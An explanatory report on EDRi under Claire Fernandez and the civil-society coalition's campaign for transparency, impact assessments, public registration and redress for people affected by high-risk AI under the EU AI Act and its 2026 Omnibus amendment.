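# Claire Fernandez and EDRi on accountability, transparency and redress for people affected by AI

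## Claire Fernandez, EDRi and the case for rights for affected people

Claire Fernandez is a human rights advocate who led European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights groups, from November 2018 until 2025. During that time the European Union wrote its AI Act, the first comprehensive law on artificial intelligence, and EDRi coordinated a coalition of civil-society groups that tried to change it. Part of the campaign focused on people affected by AI systems they do not operate, such as a job applicant ranked low by hiring software or a family whose benefits claim is flagged by a fraud model. The coalition wanted these affected persons to learn when a company or authority had used AI on them, to be able to complain, and to get redress, meaning that somebody examines the decision and corrects it or pays compensation.

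### Fernandez at EDRi

Her earlier career had little to do with technology. According to EDRi's *Welcoming our new Executive Director Claire Fernandez!* (2018), she represented the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe in Bosnia and Kosovo from 2008 to 2010, advising local authorities on good governance and minority rights. She also advised the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights and, as a consultant, led an Open Society Foundations campaign on reform of the European Court of Human Rights. In February 2013 she became deputy director of the European Network Against Racism. She started at EDRi on 19 November 2018, in charge of strategy, finances and daily management. SOMO's *Claire Fernandez* page lists her as a member of the research group's supervisory board.

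Fernandez (2024) wrote in *EDRi's leadership transition* that her mandate was to take the network through a phase of growth and to "burst the digital rights bubble". The budget almost tripled, the Brussels team doubled, and the membership grew from 44 organisations in July 2020 to more than 50. The 2020 figure comes from EDRi's *Structural Racism, Digital Rights and Technology* (2020), which makes recommendations to the European Commission on AI and automated decisions as a matter of racial justice, a subject close to Fernandez's previous job. She announced in December 2024 that she would leave the following summer. In May 2025, EDRi's *Welcoming our new Executive Director Amber Sinha* (2025) introduced her successor, a former head of the Centre for Internet and Society in India, who was to start in the last quarter of that year.

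Fernandez ran EDRi and spoke for it. Sarah Chander ran its work on the AI Act, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska from EDRi*. Chander also made much of the argument in public. Chander (2021) warned, a month before the Commission published its draft, that AI could reinforce existing discrimination, and Chander and Smith (2023) pressed the European Parliament on its lack of protection for migrants. The detailed demands were joint work, with between nine and thirteen organisations drafting each of the coalition's main texts. These organisations included Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, the Panoptykon Foundation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). EDRi's role was roughly that of coordinator, and ECNL staff Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*, thanked the group as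 the AI Coalition "coordinated by" EDRi.

Fernandez's own statements about AI are fairly general. The fullest is in a profile by the MacArthur Foundation, a US funder that has given EDRi $1.02 million since 2022. She said there that the coalition had wanted "some limits to the most harmful uses of AI", especially in policing, migration control and the public sector. It had been "partially successful", but "with a huge exception: law enforcement and migration control". She was talking about bans and restrictions, not about the Act's rules for complaints or explanations. She came closest to that subject when she said that a vision for public-interest technology should start "from the perspective of those who are affected by technological harms".

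Her other statements are about EDRi's role. In *Meet Europe's largest digital rights network shaping EU tech policy*, Fernandez (2024) told EU decision-makers that the network's "fingerprints" were in all the major EU technology laws and that its advocacy had helped put abusive AI on the agenda. In the December 2024 post announcing that she would step down, she credited EDRi's efforts with the adoption of the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, but on the AI Act she mentioned only that EDRi had led a coalition of more than 150 organisations. Chander recalled her telling Politico that EDRi was the underdog.

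Neither woman put redress first. Asked for her highest priority in the negotiations, Chander chose bans on predictive policing and on certain uses of AI in migration. She held that no technical fix could make predictive policing trustworthy, since a system that worked perfectly would only discriminate more efficiently. If she is right, a complaints procedure would not address what is wrong with such a system. But the EU did not intend to ban most of the systems it was about to regulate, and for those, the question of how to treat affected people remained.

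### How the Act works, and when

The Commission modelled the AI Act on EU product-safety law, which covers products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Under this law, a manufacturer must show before sale that a product meets certain requirements, and a national regulator, the market surveillance authority, polices products on the market. The person riding in the lift has no part in the procedure. In the Act, the equivalent of the manufacturer is the "provider", the company or body that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. The "deployer" is the company or authority that uses the system in its work, called the "user" in early drafts and the coalition's papers.

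The duties of a provider or deployer depend on the risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page currently lists nine illegal practices, including social scoring and scraping CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases. High-risk systems are legal but carry special duties. The ones at issue here are listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as policing, sorting job applications, scoring creditworthiness and deciding on welfare benefits. A third group, which includes chatbots, carries light transparency duties, and everything else is largely free of duties.

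The 2021 draft placed most duties for high-risk systems on providers, who had to test their systems, manage risks, keep documentation and design for human oversight. It placed far fewer duties on deployers and gave affected people no rights.

The Commission published that draft on 21 April 2021. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position on 6 December 2022. The European Parliament settled its own in June 2023, as Biometric Update's *Rights group says EU biometric surveillance still under debate* noted. The three institutions reached a political deal on 9 December 2023. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The coalition's members were not satisfied. In *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), Amnesty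 International reviewed the coalition's demands and found many missed opportunities.

Most of the Act, including the duties for Annex III systems, was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed those duties. The European Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), with simplification as the stated aim. The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, Parliament voted its amendments on 26 March, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the result on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028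 for AI built into regulated products.

Lawmakers explained the delay in the recitals of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They said that technical standards were late, many national authorities were not yet in place, and keeping the original date would have raised costs without good cause. Critics accept that preparations were late but object to the delay. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal*, written after Fernandez had left, called the process "a vehicle for deregulation" and said that the Commission should have supported implementation with guidance, resources and timely standards. The civil liberties group Liberties objected that high-risk systems can now run without adequate safeguards for longer. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* also criticised the law harshly but added that many of the worst proposals had failed.

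The delay also exempts more systems, because the Act's high-risk duties don't apply to systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless someone significantly changes their design afterwards. The exemption also covers further copies of the same model. A private employer could keep using an unchanged hiring tool from 2027 indefinitely without the duties ever applying to it. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, which is still a long wait for someone in dispute with a welfare office.

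### Would existing law have been enough?

The Commission explained why it had left individual rights out of its draft in the accompanying explanatory memorandum. *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), a commentary from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, quotes the passage. The Commission argued that testing, risk management and human oversight before and during use would minimise "the risk of erroneous or biased AI-assisted decisions" in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. It conceded that some violations would still happen, but said that the transparency and traceability of the systems would then make effective redress possible. AlgoSoc takes this to mean, presumably, redress through existing EU and national laws.

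The coalition responded with EDRi's *Ensure rights and redress for people impacted by AI systems*, a 2022 paper that nine organisations drafted. They argued that nobody could challenge a system for breaking the Act, that existing law put a heavy burden of proof on the person harmed, that data protection and equality law had gaps, and that people often did not know AI was involved. Some of these points are stronger than others, and events since 2022 have affected some of them.

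Under the 2021 draft, only a regulator could act if a provider skipped the required tests or an authority ran a system that the Act prohibits. A person affected by the system could sue for discrimination or misuse of personal data if the facts supported such a claim, but could not challenge the breach of the AI Act itself. The Commission's appeal to existing law does not fill this gap, because existing law covers other wrongs.

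The draft can be defended on the grounds that product law generally works this way and regulators do the checking, but only if those regulators have enough resources. In its founding statement, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), which Amnesty International also published, the coalition pointed out that the Commission foresaw between 1 and 25 full-time posts per member state for supervision. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights has since agreed that oversight matters, advising that self-assessments "only work when backed by independent oversight" from well-resourced bodies (FRA, 2025). The coalition also objected to the product-safety analogy because much of the harm comes from how an organisation uses a system, which a provider cannot fully assess before sale. For example, one welfare office may respond to a risk score with a phone call, while another may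 respond to the same score by stopping payments.

The point about people not knowing seems to me the hardest to answer — every other remedy depends on it.

Article 52 of the draft required that people be told when they were chatting with a bot, but not when a high-risk system had scored their benefits claim. The coalition rightly called this incoherent. Michael O'Flaherty, then director of the Agency for Fundamental Rights, made the broader point to ITPro that people need to know when AI is in use, how it works and how to challenge its decisions. AlgoSoc finds some merit in the Commission's approach, since a claimant might ask a national court to order disclosure of a system's technical documentation, logs and instructions. That could help claimants who have a lawyer and already suspect that software was involved.

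The coalition's case on data protection has weakened. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives special safeguards against decisions based "solely" on automated processing of personal data. The 2022 paper interpreted this as excluding most cases in which a human gives final approval. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice read the rule more widely in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that an automated score counts as a decision if it plays a determining role in what follows, so the rule still applies when a bank clerk always follows the score.

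The ruling still leaves gaps. AlgoSoc gives the example of public bodies that use algorithms to pick out suspected fraudsters for human officials to investigate. These systems will often still fall outside the GDPR safeguards, as will systems that use anonymised or aggregated data. Welfare fraud detection was among the uses that worried the coalition most, so the ruling narrowed the coalition's argument but did not refute it.

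Equality law protects a fixed list of characteristics, such as sex and ethnic origin, and the coalition argued that indirect discrimination by an automated system is often hard to prove. EU law eases the burden by requiring the other side to disprove discrimination once a claimant shows facts that suggest it. In a Dutch case, a complainant against a university recalls, in a first-person account published by the chemicals company BASF, that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough evidence in 2022 to suggest algorithmic discrimination. That shifted the burden to the university, which produced counterevidence. The complaint failed in October 2023, when the Institute concluded that the software might well be discriminatory but that nobody had conclusively proved discrimination in this complainant's own case.

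Better access to information might or might not have changed that result. The legal scholar Machiko Kanetake attributes the difficulty partly to closed data and code, but also to equality law itself, which relies on judges' intuitive, case-by-case assessment and copes badly with discrimination by AI. No right in the AI Act would fix that. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) instead proposed changing national anti-discrimination laws. None of the coalition's seven amendments of 2022 would have reversed the burden of proof. They were meant to help people indirectly, through information they could demand and regulators who would investigate their complaints.

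The Commission's reasons for the Act do not help its case for omitting rights. Its website describes existing legislation as "insufficient" for the challenges of AI, and explains that it is often impossible to find out why a system reached a decision, which makes unfair treatment in hiring or public benefits hard to assess. A claimant who falls back on existing law still has to show the unfair treatment that the Commission says is hard to assess, even if the new duties on providers in the 2021 draft were what existing law lacked.

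### The demands from 2021 to 2023

The coalition launched its founding statement on 30 November 2021. The statement gives 114 signatories, while epicenter.works' *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) gives 115. The count had reached 123 by the 2022 paper. A third text, *EU Trilogues*, set out the demands for the final negotiations. ECNL's *150 human rights organisations call on EU institutions to protect people's rights* (2023) dates it to 12 July 2023. The 2022 paper dealt only with rights and redress, so two of its table cells are empty.

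| Demand | November 2021 | 2022 | July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment by deployers | Before any high-risk use | – | Before each high-risk use, with publication and a say for affected people |
| Public registration | Every high-risk use | – | Every high-risk use, and all uses in the public sphere |
| Information | Notice of the system, its operator and its purpose | Notice, and more on request after a significant impact | Notice, and a right to seek information |
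| Explanation | For any decision taken with the help of AI | Within the right to information | Not listed separately |
| Freedom from unlawful systems | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Complaint to a regulator | For public interest organisations | For individuals and organisations | For individuals and organisations |
| Effective remedy | For individuals and groups | Against the regulator and against the deployer | For infringement of rights |

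The coalition asked more of deployers over the two years, but the boldest individual right, not to be subject to a system that breaks the Act, was no longer among its headline requests when negotiations began. The coalition had not renounced that right, since its July 2023 statement still linked to the 2022 amendments. It also broadened its demand for a complaints mechanism, which it had sought only for organisations in 2021 but wanted for everybody from 2022.

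The duties and the rights were meant to work together. In the 2021 version, a person affected by a high-risk system would receive a notice linking to the system's entry in a public EU database. There they could read who was using the system and for what purpose, and the results of the deployer's own assessment of the harm it might do.

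## Fundamental rights impact assessments by deployers

The Commission's 2021 draft did not require a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Under its Article 29, users of high-risk systems had few duties beyond following the provider's instructions, using relevant input data and monitoring the system's operation. The coalition wanted every deployer, public or private, to identify whom the system might harm before each high-risk use, involve those people and civil society, and publish the result. The 2024 Act requires some deployers to carry out a FRIA, but not most private companies, and no deployer has to consult anybody.

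### The 2022 proposal

The coalition set out the duty as legal text in EDRi's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a 2022 paper on users' obligations drafted by nine organisations. A deployer would first identify the groups its system was likely to affect. It would then describe the system's purpose, say where and for how long it would run, and state whether the use was legal. It would assess the likely effects on fundamental rights, including indirect ones, with particular attention to marginalised people, and look for harm to the environment and the wider public interest. Finally, it would explain how it planned to reduce each harm and how well the plan was likely to work.

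Before putting the system into use, the deployer would have to notify bodies such as equality and consumer agencies, data protection authorities, unions and employers' associations, and give them six weeks to respond. It would also have to notify organisations representing any group the system put at particular risk, such as disabled claimants. It would publish the results of the assessment in the EU database and repeat the assessment for each new deployment. If it could find no adequate way to reduce the risks, it could not use the system.

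The drafters' main reason was that harm often depends on how an organisation uses a system, which was also why the coalition objected to the product-safety model. For most Annex III uses, the provider itself checks the system against the Act's technical requirements, and the drafters called this check "fundamentally ill-suited" to finding risks that arise where the system is used. They gave the example of a facial authentication system that passes every technical test but, in a particular shopping centre, could still discriminate, breach data protection law or put visitors under disproportionate surveillance. A provider cannot test for this in advance because it doesn't know who visits the centre or what the guards will do when the system rejects a face.

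The drafters also argued on political grounds that if only providers assess risks, large technology firms end up setting the terms of public services, whether or not they have the expertise, resources or motive to look for harm.

Moving the duty to the deployer does not remove the problem of motive, because a welfare office that has just paid for a fraud model has its own reasons to find little wrong with it. The coalition's proposal addressed this by letting outsiders comment and the public read the result, so those two parts mattered at least as much as the questionnaire.

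### Article 27 step by step

The 2024 text, on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, imposes the duty on two groups of deployers. The first is public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. The article does not define "public services", but the European Commission's *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples. These deployers must assess any Annex III system except those for critical infrastructure. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 6* describes the excepted systems as safety components in networks such as road traffic, water and electricity. The second group is anyone who uses AI to score creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

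The assessment has six parts. For a city welfare office that scores claims for fraud risk, they might look like this:

1. The processes in which the office will use the system, including which officials see the score and what they do with it.
2. How long and how often it will use the system, for example on every new claim for two years.
3. The categories of people likely to feel the effects, such as claimants and, less obviously, their partners and children.
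4. The specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account what the provider has disclosed. A family that the model wrongly flags might lose its income during an investigation.
5. How staff will oversee the system, following the provider's instructions.
6. What the office will do if the harm happens, including its internal governance and its complaints procedure.

The office must do this before it first uses the system, and must update the information if it later considers any of the six parts out of date. In "similar cases" it may rely on an earlier assessment, or on one the provider has already made. This saves work, but the deployer decides whether two cases are similar enough, and the assessment may then reflect the provider's view of the risks, which the coalition had called inadequate.

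After the assessment, the deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority on an official template. The authority does not have to approve them, and Article 27 sets no waiting period. A deployer may skip the notification if an authority has temporarily allowed the system into use under Article 46(1) before the normal checks are complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security, but it must still do the assessment.

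### Four uses under the scope rule

The welfare office is a public body, and Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to decide on eligibility for benefits or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The office must therefore assess a fraud model whose scores feed into such decisions. It would probably not escape this duty by arguing that the model only picks out files for investigation and decides nothing. A provider can take a system out of the high-risk category if it performs only simple or preparatory tasks, but this filter is not available for systems that profile individuals. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights warned in a press release that systems excluded by the filter can still harm people when their results are inaccurate, and that a broad reading of it could create loopholes (FRA, 2025).

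A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants must also do the assessment, because Article 27 covers credit scoring by any deployer, public or private. This applies even though lending is not among the recital's examples of public services. Article 27 does not require an assessment when the same bank uses AI to sort its own job applicants.

The private employer is exempt for the same reason. Sorting job applications is a high-risk use, so the software's provider has duties, but an ordinary company that uses it does not have to do a FRIA. A city council using the same product to fill a vacancy does have to do one, and so, on the wording of the article, does a private hospital, because the duty depends partly on what kind of organisation the deployer is. The applicant's interest in fair treatment is the same in all three places. One could defend the distinction on the grounds that a rejected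 applicant can try another firm, while a city has only one welfare office. That defence is weaker if many firms buy the same software, since they may all rank the applicant the same way.

The gap between the demand and the law is widest on fundamental rights impact assessments. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer group CECU, calls the duty to carry them out a step forward but criticises its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

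A police force that uses a high-risk system must do the assessment like any other public body. It must also notify the authority, subject to the Article 46(1) exemption, but the public will not see even a summary. The Act does not apply to systems used only for national security, and the coalition feared that governments would invoke this exception to avoid assessing surveillance systems.

These answers apply to new systems. The AI Omnibus exemption for older, unchanged systems also covers this duty, so a bank that keeps its current scoring model may never have to assess it, while the welfare office and the police only get extra time.

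### Prevention and consultation

In its April 2024 review of the final text, which Amnesty International published, the coalition took credit for getting FRIAs into the Act but doubted that they would prevent violations. It objected that deployers must list the risks and plan for what happens after harm occurs, but need not judge whether those risks are acceptable under fundamental rights law or prevent them where possible.

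The article supports this reading. The fourth part of the assessment covers risks and the sixth covers measures to take if they occur, but nothing in between requires the deployer to decide whether to go ahead. Recital 96 describes the aim the same way. A welfare office could write that its model will probably misjudge migrants' claims, describe its complaints desk, notify the authority and start using the model the same day.

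The objection needs some qualification. Human oversight, the fifth part, is supposed to catch errors before they hurt anyone, and the recital mentions complaint procedures as a way to mitigate risks. Other law still prohibits discrimination, so an office that recorded a serious risk and ignored it would be creating evidence against itself. That might encourage the office to prevent the harm, but it might just as easily lead it to write a vaguer assessment.

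The GDPR is stricter on this point. Its impact assessment for risky uses of personal data requires the organisation to judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. If the organisation cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before it starts processing. Article 27 requires neither step. The European network of national human rights institutions, ENNHRI (2025), has recommended stressing that the main purpose of FRIAs is to prevent violations. It also wants deployers to have fundamental rights expertise or seek help from people who have it.

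The coalition's other main objection was that, in the last stages of the talks, negotiators had removed the duty to involve outsiders. The final article contains no such duty. A passage in Recital 96 remains, under which deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations "where appropriate", especially in the public sector. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create obligations by themselves, so a deployer can comply without consulting anyone.

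A practical objection to the coalition's version was that small agencies would have received far more paperwork than they could read if every school, bank and employer had to notify equality bodies and wait six weeks. Limiting the duty to the riskiest public uses would have avoided much of this. Without any duty, the deployer decides whether to hear from the people best placed to know how a system goes wrong. This weakens the coalition's original argument for moving the assessment to the deployer, since knowledge of the setting includes what claimants and their advisers know.

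### Burden and duplication

Part of the case against FRIAs applies to the high-risk duties as a whole. Lawmakers called the burden of those duties "heavier than expected" when they postponed them. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by EDRi and eight other organisations that appeared after Fernandez had left, says industry wanted to go further and have FRIAs removed or replaced.

The more specific complaint is that Article 27 duplicates work. A bank scoring borrowers or a welfare office profiling claimants will usually have to do a data protection impact assessment already. Article 27 then requires a second document about the same system and the same people, possibly for a different regulator. The complaint is reasonable, and the coalition had anticipated it in its 2022 paper, proposing that deployers carry out the two assessments together and publish the fundamental rights assessment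 as an addendum to the data protection one.

The 2024 text required the FRIA to "complement" the data protection assessment where that assessment already met one of the obligations. The Omnibus replaced this with more practical wording that lets a deployer cross-refer to the relevant sections of its data protection assessment or copy them into the FRIA, and requires the official template to allow for this.

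EDRi did not object to cross-references to an existing data protection assessment where it covers the same ground. It feared that deployers would claim that the data protection assessment covers everything and skip the rest. A data protection assessment deals with harm from the processing of personal data, whereas a system can also do harm through its design, through automation itself or through data that is not personal. EDRi conceded that a good data protection assessment should consider all fundamental rights, but said that in practice most organisations concentrate on data security.

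EDRi is a campaigning organisation, but there is similar criticism from a more detached source. In *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, Rijo (2026) quotes a note for the Commission's research department, whose author found that data protection assessments pay limited attention to other rights in practice. According to the note, justifying a decision in data protection categories "largely obscures the rationale" of the assessment with regard to those other rights.

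The new wording gives little legal support to the shortcut that EDRi fears. A deployer can refer to its data protection assessment only where that assessment already meets an obligation, and it must still cover all six parts of the fundamental rights impact assessment. However, an understaffed authority might not notice an inadequate cross-reference.

The burden on deployers is lighter than complaints about the high-risk duties in general suggest, because most private companies are exempt, deployers can reuse earlier work, and the Commission is supplying the questionnaire. Small public bodies have the best grounds for complaint, because Article 27 makes no exception for size, so a small municipality must complete the same six parts as a ministry. Sirpa Rautio, the director of the Agency for Fundamental Rights, argued when the agency's 2025 study came out that assessing these risks is also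 good for business, because it creates legal certainty. She welcomed simpler regulation, but "not at the expense of fundamental rights".

### Preparations by late 2026

That study offers the best available evidence on how ready organisations are. FRA's *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025) covers asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. According to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*, researchers conducted 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts, as well as focus groups and interviews with people whose rights were at stake. In her slides on the study, the agency's Nienke van der Have (2025) dates the fieldwork to 2024 and notes that the interviews coincided with the adoption of the Act and that the people interviewed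 were uncertain about it.

Many developers, sellers and users of high-risk AI did not know how to systematically assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights. Providers were generally aware of risks to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination, but many did not consider other rights. Providers of tools that measure children's reading ability, for example, often failed to consider the right to education. Many also relied on human oversight to reduce risks, although the people overseeing a system may trust it too much or miss its mistakes.

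These findings only partly support the coalition's 2022 argument. Providers do miss risks, but a provider of reading software that forgets about the right to education has missed something it could have foreseen without observing the software in use. Better guidance might fix that, whereas the coalition had argued that providers cannot see some risks however careful they are. The findings also apply to deployers, so making them responsible for assessments will not by itself produce good ones. The 38 interviews covered five countries and five areas, an average of fewer than two per combination, so they can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. None of the interviewees had yet had to comply with Article 27.

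The research department's note on ethics reviews of EU-funded projects, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, gives a fairly detailed method for doing an assessment. The legal expert Mantelero (2026) wrote it for researchers who use AI and for the ethics experts who review their proposals. The note is dated May 2026 but drew press coverage only in November. For each right separately, the researcher considers how likely the harm is, how many people it could reach, how serious it would be and how hard it would be to undo, and then rates the risk as low, medium, high or very high.

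The method uses no numerical scores and does not average across rights. An average can hide the worst result. If a fraud model poses a low risk to privacy and freedom of expression but a very high risk to the right to social assistance, the average risk would be moderate, even though families could lose their benefits.

Mantelero presents the method as aligned with the AI Act. Rijo reports that the examples in its annex include credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, two uses that Article 27 covers. But the note "does not constitute official EU guidance" and does not mention the Omnibus, and a bank does not have to follow it.

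In December 2025, ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which addresses deployers more directly. They described the temptation to reduce the assessment to a simple checklist as strong and "inherently dangerous".

The official template is still a draft. It is a questionnaire that follows the structure of Article 27. The AI Office, the Commission department that helps enforce the Act, developed it with input from the Agency for Fundamental Rights. It came out on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, with a draft explanatory notice on who must do an assessment and when. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027, and deployers had until 4 December to volunteer to try the template on one of their systems. Once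 the text is final, deployers will have to use it, and the Commission plans to offer it as an automated online tool.

The duty itself starts on 2 December 2027. Civil society groups can use the consultation to ask that the template include questions about whether a risk is acceptable and whom the deployer has consulted. Such questions might prompt a conscientious welfare office to reconsider using a harmful system, but they could not oblige any office to hold it back, because the template can only help deployers meet the duties already in Article 27.

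## Public registration of high-risk uses

The Commission's 2021 draft already included an EU database, but only providers had to register in it. The coalition wanted deployers to publish their assessments there and register each high-risk use too. Its July 2023 statement, published by Amnesty International, extended the registration demand to every use of AI in the public sphere.

### Products and uses

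Suppose a company sells a fraud-detection model to forty welfare offices. If only the company registers, the database has one entry, which gives the model's name, maker and purpose. The offices have to register too, because a claimant can't learn from that entry whether her own welfare office uses the model.

In August 2021, EDRi's *Submission to European Commission adoption consultation on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) asked for registration of all high-risk systems "put into use", so that individuals and civil society could find out which were in operation. Three months later, the coalition's founding statement asked that each entry also describe the people affected and the context and purpose of the use.

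The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch published an issue paper on the database in April 2022, and the July 2023 statement links to it. AlgorithmWatch (2023) later proposed amendments that would have required a user to complete a new entry for each use of a high-risk system. A city that bought a risk model for housing benefit and later applied it to childcare subsidies would have had to register twice. Public authorities would have had to register every use of any AI system, whatever its risk.

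That last part is the hardest to defend, because it would have covered spam filters and translation tools, and a claimant looking for the fraud model might have had to search through thousands of trivial entries. But it would also have prevented a public body from avoiding the register by arguing that its system was low-risk.

The European Parliament's negotiators took up only part of the demand. Their draft report of April 2022 proposed that public authorities register their high-risk uses of AI, because these authorities face "increased transparency expectations in democratic societies" (European Parliament, 2022). In *A milestone in the AI Act negotiations*, AlgorithmWatch welcomed this but objected that the draft left out private companies and the public sector's other uses of AI. The final Act also leaves out both.

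The Parliament's reason explains why private deployers are exempt, because voters need to know what their government does and a bank isn't accountable to voters. But as with the FRIA, whether the deployer is public or private makes no difference to a rejected applicant. Recital 131 allows other deployers to register voluntarily, though few companies have much reason to do so if their competitors don't.

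### What providers and public bodies enter

According to the European Commission's *Article 49* page, a provider must register itself and its Annex III system before putting the system on the market or into service. The Commission's *Annex 8* page lists what the provider enters: its contact details, the system's trade name and purpose, a short description of the system's input data and operating logic, the member states where it is available, and whether it is still on the market. The provider also uploads any certificate, the declaration that the system complies with the Act, and the instructions for use.

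The instructions may be the most useful part for someone disputing a decision. The Act requires them to cover the system's accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may put people's rights at risk. A claimant's lawyer could compare them with what the welfare office did.

A public authority that uses the system, or a contractor acting on its behalf, makes a separate entry with five items:

1. The deployer's name and contact details.
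2. The name and contact details of the person who submits the entry.
3. A link to the provider's entry.
4. A summary of the findings of the fundamental rights impact assessment.
5. A summary of the data protection impact assessment, where the deployer had to do one.

This is the only place where the Act requires a FRIA to be made public, and it requires only a summary, whereas the coalition had wanted the results themselves. The form also has no field for the purpose of the specific use or for the people it affects, both of which the coalition requested in 2021. A careful office will mention them in its FRIA summary, but the annex sets no minimum content, so a less careful one could write just two sentences about "appropriate safeguards".

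Under Article 26, as reproduced on the legal site Springlex, a public authority that finds a provider has not registered a high-risk system must not use the system and must inform the provider or distributor. This gives companies that sell to governments a commercial reason to register.

The European Commission's *Article 71* page adds that the public part must be easy to navigate and machine-readable, so researchers should be able to download the entries and count, for example, how many cities use the same product. The public will not normally see entries for systems that a provider is still testing in real-world conditions outside a regulatory sandbox, unless the provider agrees. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

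### Looking up the four uses

A benefits claimant would learn the most from the database. If the welfare office's fraud model is a new high-risk system, she could find the office's entry, follow the link to the product and read both summaries. But she would not learn whether the model had scored her claim, because the database describes systems and deployers and has no records of individual cases.

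The loan applicant could find credit-scoring products, but not which bank uses them. The bank doesn't have to publish even a summary of its FRIA. Its name will appear in the register only if it develops its own scoring model, rather than buying one from a supplier, and puts it into service under its own name. It then counts as a provider and must register the system.

The register helps the job applicant only if he already knows which software the employer uses. He could then look up its purpose and instructions. If he had applied to the city council instead, he could have searched for the council by name.

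Someone the police have assessed using a high-risk system would find nothing about it in the database, because both the provider and the police register in a section closed to the public.

Even the welfare office's entry may take years to appear, because the AI Omnibus exemption for older, unchanged systems also applies to registration. Under the same exemption, a private company's older hiring product may never be registered.

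### The non-public section

The closed section covers high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, including biometric systems used in those areas. It holds less information than the public section. Under *Article 49*, providers leave out the description of data and logic, the certificates, the declaration of compliance and the instructions for use. A police force enters only the first three of the five items above, which leaves out both impact assessment summaries.

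Only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise these systems may read the entries, so journalists, defence lawyers and members of parliament have no access. The national authorities are either data protection regulators or bodies that meet the same conditions of independence.

On registration, the coalition ended up with less than the Commission had originally proposed. The Commission's 2021 draft included police systems in a fully public database and left out only their instructions for use. EDRi objected even to that omission. By July 2023 the coalition was asking negotiators to avoid "any exemption" from registration for police and migration bodies, and to let the public know what they deploy, when and how. Fernandez's remark about a "huge exception" was about bans and restrictions, but it would apply equally well to the register.

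The case for secrecy is that a public list of police tools could help suspects avoid detection or help hackers choose which products to attack. The European Commission's prototype of the database, *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, accordingly describes the hidden entries as "security-relevant systems". The argument is serious when applied to software that looks for hidden patterns in an investigation, because a suspect who knows what the software looks for might change his behaviour.

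It works much less well for a system that helps officials examine visa or asylum applications. The applicants already know that the state is assessing them, and knowing the product's name would do little to help them cheat. They are in a similar position to a benefits claimant, whose welfare office has to register publicly.

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) had already criticised the secrecy in the draft Act in *Reclaiming transparency*. The final version keeps more secret than security seems to require. Lawmakers could have made public the name of each police force and the general type of system it uses, while withholding the technical details. That would have met much of the coalition's demand and probably would not have helped criminals.

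Security concerns also don't explain why the closed section leaves out the summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment, since only regulators and the Commission can read that section. The omission matters less because the regulator normally receives the assessment's results separately.

### Systems that providers declare low-risk

A system on the Annex III list is not always high-risk. Article 6, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, lets a provider conclude that its system poses no significant risk because it meets at least one of four conditions:

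- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a common format.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed, for example by polishing the language of a letter.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it. A tool that checks whether a teacher's marks are consistent might qualify.
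- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating documents.

Like the fraud model, most software that ranks job applicants does not qualify for this exemption because it profiles people. But the provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, and nobody has to approve that decision before the product goes on sale. The provider must write down its reasoning, show it to a national authority on request, and register the system. If that decision is correct, the provider avoids the duties for high-risk systems, and the deployer does not have to do a FRIA.

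The coalition asked negotiators in July 2023 to remove this option, arguing that companies would have an incentive to under-classify their own systems. The option stayed, which gave critics more reason to care about registration, because registration at least puts each provider's decision on public record.

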